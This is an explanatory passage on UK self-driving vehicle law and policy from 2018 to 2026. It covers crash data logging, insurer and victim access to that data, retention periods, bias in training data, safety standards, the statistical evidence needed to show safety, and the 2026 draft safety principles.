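After an ordinary crash, insurers rely heavily on their own customer's account. But the user of a self-driving car may not have been looking at the road, and may be the injured person making the claim. Users also have less reason to help, because their conduct and no-claims bonus are unlikely to be at stake. A car without a user-in-charge may have had nobody in it to give an account.

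Automated cars have two recording systems. An event data recorder responds to sharp deceleration and stores details such as speed and braking. Its data is anonymous because it is meant to help authorities study patterns of crashes, not decide who was at fault. Claims therefore depend on the second system, the control log. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, this log records the time whenever the lane-keeping system turns on or off, issues a transition demand (a request for the driver to take over) or detects a collision. It may miss a light impact, such as one with a motorcyclist, and the rules do not require it to record the car's location.

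Witnesses usually know where a collision happened more precisely than when, so the Commissions proposed adding location to the recorded data. Of 85 respondents, 67 agreed and two disagreed. Richard Birch of Acromas Insurance said that cars without location data would become uninsurable. The SMMT agreed in principle, partly because German law already required location data.

Direct Line thought that recording only the start and end of an automated journey would not be enough. For example, a car might drive itself about 40 miles from near Reading to near Swindon, and a motorcyclist might say that it clipped them on the way. If the sensors missed the contact, the log would show that the car was driving itself at the time, but not that it was at the scene. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's joint report recommended recording the date, time and location of each activation, deactivation,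 transition demand and detected collision. This minimum does not solve Direct Line's problem, although the Commissions left the authorisation authority free to require more.

More frequent recording would, however, strengthen the privacy objections. Oxbotica, one of the two opponents, feared that police could search databases to find out which vehicles had been in a particular place. The other, the Motorcycle Action Group, did not trust the state to keep so much data secure. The Faculty of Advocates was concerned about the confidentiality of people's journeys to see their lawyers. Oxbotica also made the practical objection that satellite positioning does not work in underground car parks and that some automated vehicles do not use it.

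### Access for insurers and for victims

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays first but has no automatic right to the car's data. In Question 56, the Law Commissions asked whether those who control the data should have to disclose what insurers need to decide claims fairly and accurately. Of 80 respondents, 63 agreed, five disagreed and 12 answered "other".

NFU Mutual was concerned that insurers might have to accept or deny liability before seeing the crash data, because court rules set strict time limits for investigating a claim. It wanted a deadline for disclosure, with sanctions for missing it, and warned that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some makes of car. Insurers also worried that manufacturers would favour their own insurance partners.

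The SMMT strongly disagreed with the proposal. It thought the word "necessary" would give insurers "carte blanche", and wanted the law to list the data they could have. It cited a French law that covers only data on whether the system was on and the conditions in which the human took back control. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to be cautious, because an insurer that has paid a victim may look through the same data for grounds to sue the manufacturer. Burges Salmon read "necessary" more narrowly, as meaning a targeted and proportionate way to achieve a specific purpose.

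The SMMT, Stellantis and Renault also wanted the owner or registered keeper to consent before anyone shared the data. The Commissions replied that owners might refuse if the data showed that they had been driving and were at fault. This is a strong objection, since owners could withhold the data when it was most needed. The Commissions recommended the duty without a consent requirement, and argued that the duty would also help companies by giving them a clear legal basis for sharing personal data.

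Giving insurers a right to crash data does not necessarily help the people making claims. APIL and the Forum of Complex Injury Solicitors (FOCIS), which represent injured people's lawyers, raised the needs of victims, their families and their lawyers. Victims claim against the insurer, so under the Commissions' proposal the opposing side would receive the evidence first. The recommended duty to share data was owed only to insurers. Direct Line had asked for regulatory controls so that insurers could obtain data without court orders, but victims might still have to go to court for it.

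### Six months or 21 years

A right to data is of little use if the company has already deleted it. The UN rules require a log that can hold about six months of use. The Commissions proposed keeping the data for three years, the usual time limit for starting an injury claim, and 36 of 73 respondents agreed. Of the rest, some wanted a longer period and others a shorter one.

| Period | Who favoured it | Reason |
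|---|---|---|
| Six months | SMMT, ITS UK (a transport technology association) | Matches German law and avoids extra cost |
| Three years | BLM Law, Scotland's senior judges | Covers most injury claims |
| Four years | DAC Beachcroft, the barrister Paul Erdunast | Leaves a margin for late claims |
| Six years | Direct Line | Covers claims against the insurer |
| Eight years | Amey, an infrastructure company | Matches the average life of a vehicle |
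| Ten years, after a serious injury or death | FOCIS | Protects people who lack mental capacity |
| 21 years | Motor Insurers' Bureau | Protects people injured as children |

The consultancy Momentum wanted no limit for now. The SMMT suggested the government could instead shorten the time limit for claims to match how long the data is kept. KPMG noted that the shorter limit would have to apply to every road crash, because claimants cannot be expected to know whether the car that hit them could drive itself.

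One of APIL's two arguments for a longer period was that many people claim at the last moment, and it would be unjust to delete the data the next day. The Commissions accepted this and recommended 39 months, which included three extra months for finding and preserving the data. If an insurer asked for the data within that time, the company would have to keep them until it had handed them over.

APIL's second argument was that people injured as children would struggle to prove that the system had been on, because the log could be deleted long before their deadline to sue. In England and Wales, the three-year period for suing runs from a child's eighteenth birthday, so a child injured at five may have until 21. The company could delete the log after 39 months, when the child is eight, almost 13 years before the deadline. In Scotland, where the period runs from 16, the gap would be almost 11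 years. The car's insurer would probably be the same whether or not the system had been on, but without the log the claimant might have to show that a human driver was negligent.

BLM Law thought three years was plenty of time to notify an insurer, even on behalf of a child. Scotland's senior judges thought very late claims were too rare to justify keeping vast amounts of data. The Commissions likewise aimed to cover the great majority of claims, not all of them. After the joint report was published, the New Law Journal predicted that claimant groups would not welcome a three-year period, because children have longer to bring claims. It thought even 39 months would probably be too short for some injury cases.

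The amount of data companies would have to keep depends on what they record. Five AI considered it sustainable to keep data for three years if a car recorded about 1 MB a minute. At one hour's driving a day, that is 60 MB a day, or about 66 GB over three years. Five AI put the total at 1 TB, which implies about 15 hours' driving a day, more typical of a busy taxi than a private car. The control log is far smaller. The Commissions described it as a simple text file with around 5,000 entries a year, or roughly 16,000 over 39 months. Even at 100 bytes an entry, that would be less than 2 MB.

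The cost of storage is therefore a weak argument against keeping the log for longer, but a stronger one against keeping camera footage. Privacy is a more serious objection, because even a small file can reveal years of someone's movements. The Faculty of Advocates doubted that any retention period measured in years would be proportionate under the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Krupa (2022), in *UK report on automated cars spotlights major data-protection questions ahead*, expected companies to ask how the retention proposals fitted existing privacy law and what they would cost.

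### What Parliament left to regulations

The Commissions wanted the new Act itself to oblige companies to give insurers data. Section 14 instead allows ministers to impose requirements on collecting and sharing information. Its list of possible recipients includes insurers, manufacturers and public authorities, but not victims. The list is not exhaustive, so ministers may be able to add victims. Any requirement to share must state its purpose, which partly addresses the SMMT's fear of open-ended requests. The section does not mention owners' consent and sets no retention period.

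Section 15 allows ministers to require the nomination of an individual but does not oblige them to, so this requirement also depends on further rules. Until ministers set the data requirements, the 39-month retention period remains only a recommendation, and section 14 alone does not entitle an insurer or a victim to a crash record.

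## Safety standards, vulnerable road users and machine learning, 2018 to 2026

The government has to judge how a self-driving car will behave before it goes on the road. This is harder when engineers train the software on examples instead of writing out every rule. The software learns from recordings of traffic what cyclists look like and how pedestrians tend to move. If few wheelchair users appear in the recordings, it may be worse at recognising them.

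### Training data and edging through crowds

In their first consultation, the Law Commissions asked whether training data should be audited to reduce the risk of bias. Of the 115 respondents to the question, 69 said yes, six said no and 40 commented without choosing, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2019 analysis. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians negotiate, cited early research suggesting that older people may step out more assertively because they expect drivers to give way. A car that took age into account might predict their movements better and hit fewer of them, but it would be acting on a stereotype. The University of York pointed to a German ethics commission's principle against decisions based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Five AI would accept differences between groups as long as everyone had a common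 minimum level of safety.

Many supporters of auditing the datasets doubted that audits would find much. Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, noted that bias can also come from the labels people attach to the data, the structure of the algorithm or the definition of success. The developer Propelmee said that some of the data no longer existed, such as the steering corrections a human makes during training. The SMMT objected that the datasets are trade secrets and that nobody would accept liability for a leak. Like Mills & Reeve, it wanted regulators to test the finished system. Testing is the better approach because balanced data does not guarantee balanced behaviour, but it finds only the failures that somebody thinks to test for.

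The Commissions also asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move faced some chance of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly for limited circumstances. DeafblindUK would accept it only if the sensors could stop the car before it touched anyone.

Fox defended the idea with game theory. He argued that if pedestrians know a car will always stop, they can save time by stepping in front of it without penalty, so on a busy street they will keep doing it and the car will never move. Fox concluded that the car must pose some small but credible threat, either of hitting people or of penalising them in some other way. A penalty short of injury would satisfy this argument, such as Apollo Vehicle Safety's deliberately provocative suggestion of spraying water ahead of the car. Apollo thought contact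 was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

Others wanted to use the criminal law as a deterrent. The taxi firm Addison Lee suggested making it an offence to impede an automated vehicle. A group of rights of way managers pointed out that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway.

### Recognising people, and alerting them

The National Federation of the Blind UK asked for cars that detect white canes. Sustrans wanted them to detect tandems, recumbents, electrically assisted bikes and children's bikes too, which differ in size and shape. In the third consultation, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted evidence that cars could identify people in different kinds of wheelchair and, if the system worked by spotting leg movements, people in robes or skirts. HORIBA MIRA noted that people with guide dogs may cross the road differently from other pedestrians.

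Respondents disagreed about whether the authorities should consult road user groups on which scenarios to test. The British Motorcyclists Federation said that its members could describe near misses that existing databases lacked. Five AI thought that the choice should be based on risk, not lobbying, and that it would be unreasonable to require a car to notice a cyclist turning their head. AXA expected the groups to offer biased opinion instead of facts. These are good reasons not to let the groups choose the tests, but developers can only assess the risk of situations they know about, and consultation could reveal others.

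Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. This equality duty would bind the regulator but not the company, so the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked how a regulator could fulfil it. The most common suggestion among the 73 responses was to make companies address equality in the safety case, according to their analysis of the third round. BLM Law wanted companies to run each test scenario with defined groups, including children, older people, a range of ethnicities and wheelchair users. Guide Dogs thought the best safeguard was to involve people with sight loss early in development.

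Wayve asked regulators to be pragmatic, arguing that developers have to begin with the passengers who are technically easier or more profitable to serve. This is a reasonable argument for serving some passengers before others, but it does not justify a car that is worse at detecting some pedestrians.

Hearing loss caused much less disagreement. About one in six people in the UK have hearing loss, which does not stop them driving but could make them miss an audible transition demand. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted alerts that people with hearing loss could use, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) wanted vibrating alerts in every system, not just in adapted cars. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee said that if someone adapts a car for a disabled user, the company behind the driving system should remain responsible for the adaptation's safety. This would protect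 small adaptation firms, but it would also give the driving system company a reason to forbid adaptations.

### How safe is safe enough?

The Commissions proposed that a self-driving car must be "safe enough" without human monitoring. Oxbotica replied that the concept was too broad to test, Direct Line called it subjective, and the Faculty of Advocates called it vague.

Question 4 offered three more definite standards. Of 89 respondents, 24 (27%) wanted automated vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, 22 (25%) wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, and five (6%) wanted them to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38 (43%) chose none of these.

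The average human driver is the easiest standard to meet, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. The SMMT favoured a similar standard and argued that a higher one would lead to more deaths by delaying the technology. APIL also preferred the average. Cycling UK wanted cars never to drive in a way that would be marked against a learner in a driving test.

BLM Law warned that an average can conceal a shift of risk from one group to another. Transport for London recorded 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. If, for example, automated cars prevented every casualty among car occupants but caused 10% more among the other group, the total would fall by about 260. The roads would be safer on average, but about 315 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would be killed or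 seriously injured.

Another weakness of comparing machines with human drivers is that they make different mistakes. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research gave the example of motorway roadworks, after which crews often tar over old white lines. A person ignores the dark strips, but the strips might confuse a system that looks for contrast. A car could match a careful driver's overall record and still make errors that no careful driver would. HORIBA MIRA suggested judging the car's response to each incident against a competent driver, and its overall success rate against the average motorist.

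### The evidence problem

HORIBA MIRA also observed that nobody had ever been able to compare the accident rate of a new form of transport with that of its predecessor before the new one was widely used.

Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile and a new system is exactly as dangerous. If deaths are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A company therefore needs to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system is no worse.

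About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, where vehicles cover roughly 335 billion miles a year. The death rate, *r*, is therefore about 4.8 per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles' death rate is no higher, a company would need them to drive 3/*r*, or about 630 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 125 years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the company would need nearly a billion miles. Careful and competent drivers presumably cause fewer deaths per mile than the average, so showing that the vehicles match them would take longer.

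Serious-injury crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars in the United States had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by January 2025, with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the British rate ordinary traffic would have about a three in four chance of covering that distance without a death.

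A software update weakens the evidence a company has from miles already driven, because the old version drove them. When engineers change a written rule, they can often trace which behaviour it affects. Retraining adjusts many of the system's internal values at once, so an improvement in one situation can change how the car behaves in another. HORIBA MIRA imagined a company correcting a car that failed to stop for dogs, after which the car started stopping for paper bags.

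If miles driven on earlier versions no longer counted, a company that updated its software every month would need about 150,000 cars, again driving 50,000 miles a year each, to replace the evidence before the next update. In practice, the company would run the new version through the old tests and argue that most of the earlier record still applied. The strength of that argument depends on how well the tests cover the situations the car will meet.

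The Commissions asked whether British regulators should be able to approve a software update that applied only in the UK, without sending the manufacturer back to the foreign authority that first approved the car. Of 47 respondents, 26 said yes and 16 said no. Highways England feared that even a change for one country could interfere with the underlying software. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought companies should register every update but seek prior approval only for the most significant. With trained software, however, it may take extensive testing to tell whether a change is significant.

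### Whether the framework suits software that changes

The framework's main advantage is that companies are judged on their results and can choose their own methods. Of 73 respondents, 56 supported the proposal for a safety case backed by guidance, audits and some independent tests. HORIBA MIRA thought the technology too immature for prescriptive rules. The Faculty of Advocates saw dangers both in trusting manufacturers' claims and in relying on fixed tests, as the diesel emissions scandal had shown.

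Scarlett Milligan, a barrister, warned that putting technical standards in secondary legislation would hinder regular updates, and she preferred guidance or a code of practice. The 2024 Act follows this approach only in part. Ministers publish the safety principles in a separate statement, but the Act leaves many other requirements to regulations. Ministers can change regulations without a new Act, but regulations are secondary legislation, so Milligan's warning still applies to them.

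The Act also requires supervision after a vehicle is first approved. The company must ensure that its vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, and ministers must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and report every year. This monitoring depends on cars being able to detect collisions. A United Nations telecommunications group imagined a case in which an empty automated car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road, and nobody sees it. When the group responded in 2021, no international or EU rule required the car to detect a low-impact collision. Under a proposal for a "digital commentary", the car would record when it detected Molly, how it classified her, how it expected her to move and what it decided to do. Such a record would be especially useful for machine-learning software, because investigators cannot simply read the reasons for a decision in the code.

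BLM Law and Burges Salmon identified a gap in the draft offences for misleading the regulator. A safety case could be accurate when the company submitted it but become wrong after an update. BLM Law found no duty to correct it, and Burges Salmon could not tell whether there was one. Mobileye accepted a duty to report new information, provided nobody used that information to condemn the company's earlier statements.

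The Act partly addresses this problem by making the company responsible for the vehicle's continuing safety. It also lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, and the Department for Transport said these could require companies to keep vehicles up to date. The conditions will determine whether every significant update requires a revised safety case, but in June 2026 the department had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

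Neither the final report nor the Act settled product liability for software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but the International Underwriting Association said the 1987 Act assumes a physical product that does not change. A producer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. If an update arrives three years after the sale, it is unclear which of the two dates counts. The Bar Council added that the law bars claims after ten years, although many vehicles last longer.

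Of 60 respondents, 42 agreed that any review should cover all product liability, not just automated vehicles. Thompsons and DAC Beachcroft wanted a separate review for vehicles. Thompsons argued that the technology was moving fast and put lives at risk. The Commissions still favoured a general review. This leaves victims better protected than insurers, which have to sue the manufacturer to recover their money. NFU Mutual feared that smaller insurers could not afford to sue.

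### From "careful and competent" to the draft principles

In 2022 the Commissions chose none of the three standards and left the decision to ministers, as the Faculty of Advocates had suggested. The government then proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as competent and careful as people expect human drivers to be. In the consultation that followed, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it.

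Parliament put the phrase "careful and competent" into the 2024 Act, which requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles. They must frame the principles with the aim of ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the use of these vehicles makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

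The government called for evidence on the statement in 2025 and received 80 responses. According to the Department for Transport's summary, none came from a disability group or an academic body, so the government had less direct evidence from disabled people than the Commissions had in 2018. Some respondents thought the careful and competent standard was too low for machines that never get distracted. Others warned that biased training data would limit what the vehicles could do, and that a machine might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

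On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles. They cover obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, improving safety for all, protecting vulnerable road users, responding to emergency services, staying within the system's limits and suiting the territory. The department set the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers, though the Act would have allowed a higher one. It stressed in a press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), that this was higher than the standard of the average driver.

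The department rejected a numerical target because early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, as the calculation above suggests, and collision figures would arrive too late to inform the first authorisations. It proposed to assess behaviour instead, assuming that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. That assumption is weaker for machines than for people. An examiner who sees a learner handle a junction well can assume that the learner can also tell a tarred-over line from a lane marking, but the same performance by a car is much weaker evidence that it can do so.

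On vulnerable road users, the department says in its explanation that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, but the sixth principle in its draft rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. In the London example, ministers would have to decide whether 10% more casualties among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists was disproportionate.

The tenth principle comes closest to the old proposal for data audits. Under it, data from human drivers should be representative of comparable places and of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. But it concerns the evidence used to judge a car's safety and does not require anyone to inspect the training data.

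The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft as a sensible foundation but called for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The association had raised a similar problem in the third consultation, when it predicted that a court would probably have to work out what a competent and careful driver would achieve. It preferred a standard based on fault accidents.

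London's robotaxi service in 2026 is supervised, so it does not yet test the new standard. Under the Act, a vehicle is not driving itself if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess how cars behave in commercial pilots, and they expect it to support full authorisation later. Supervised trials can also provide evidence, but when the supervisor takes over, nobody finds out for certain what the car would have done next.
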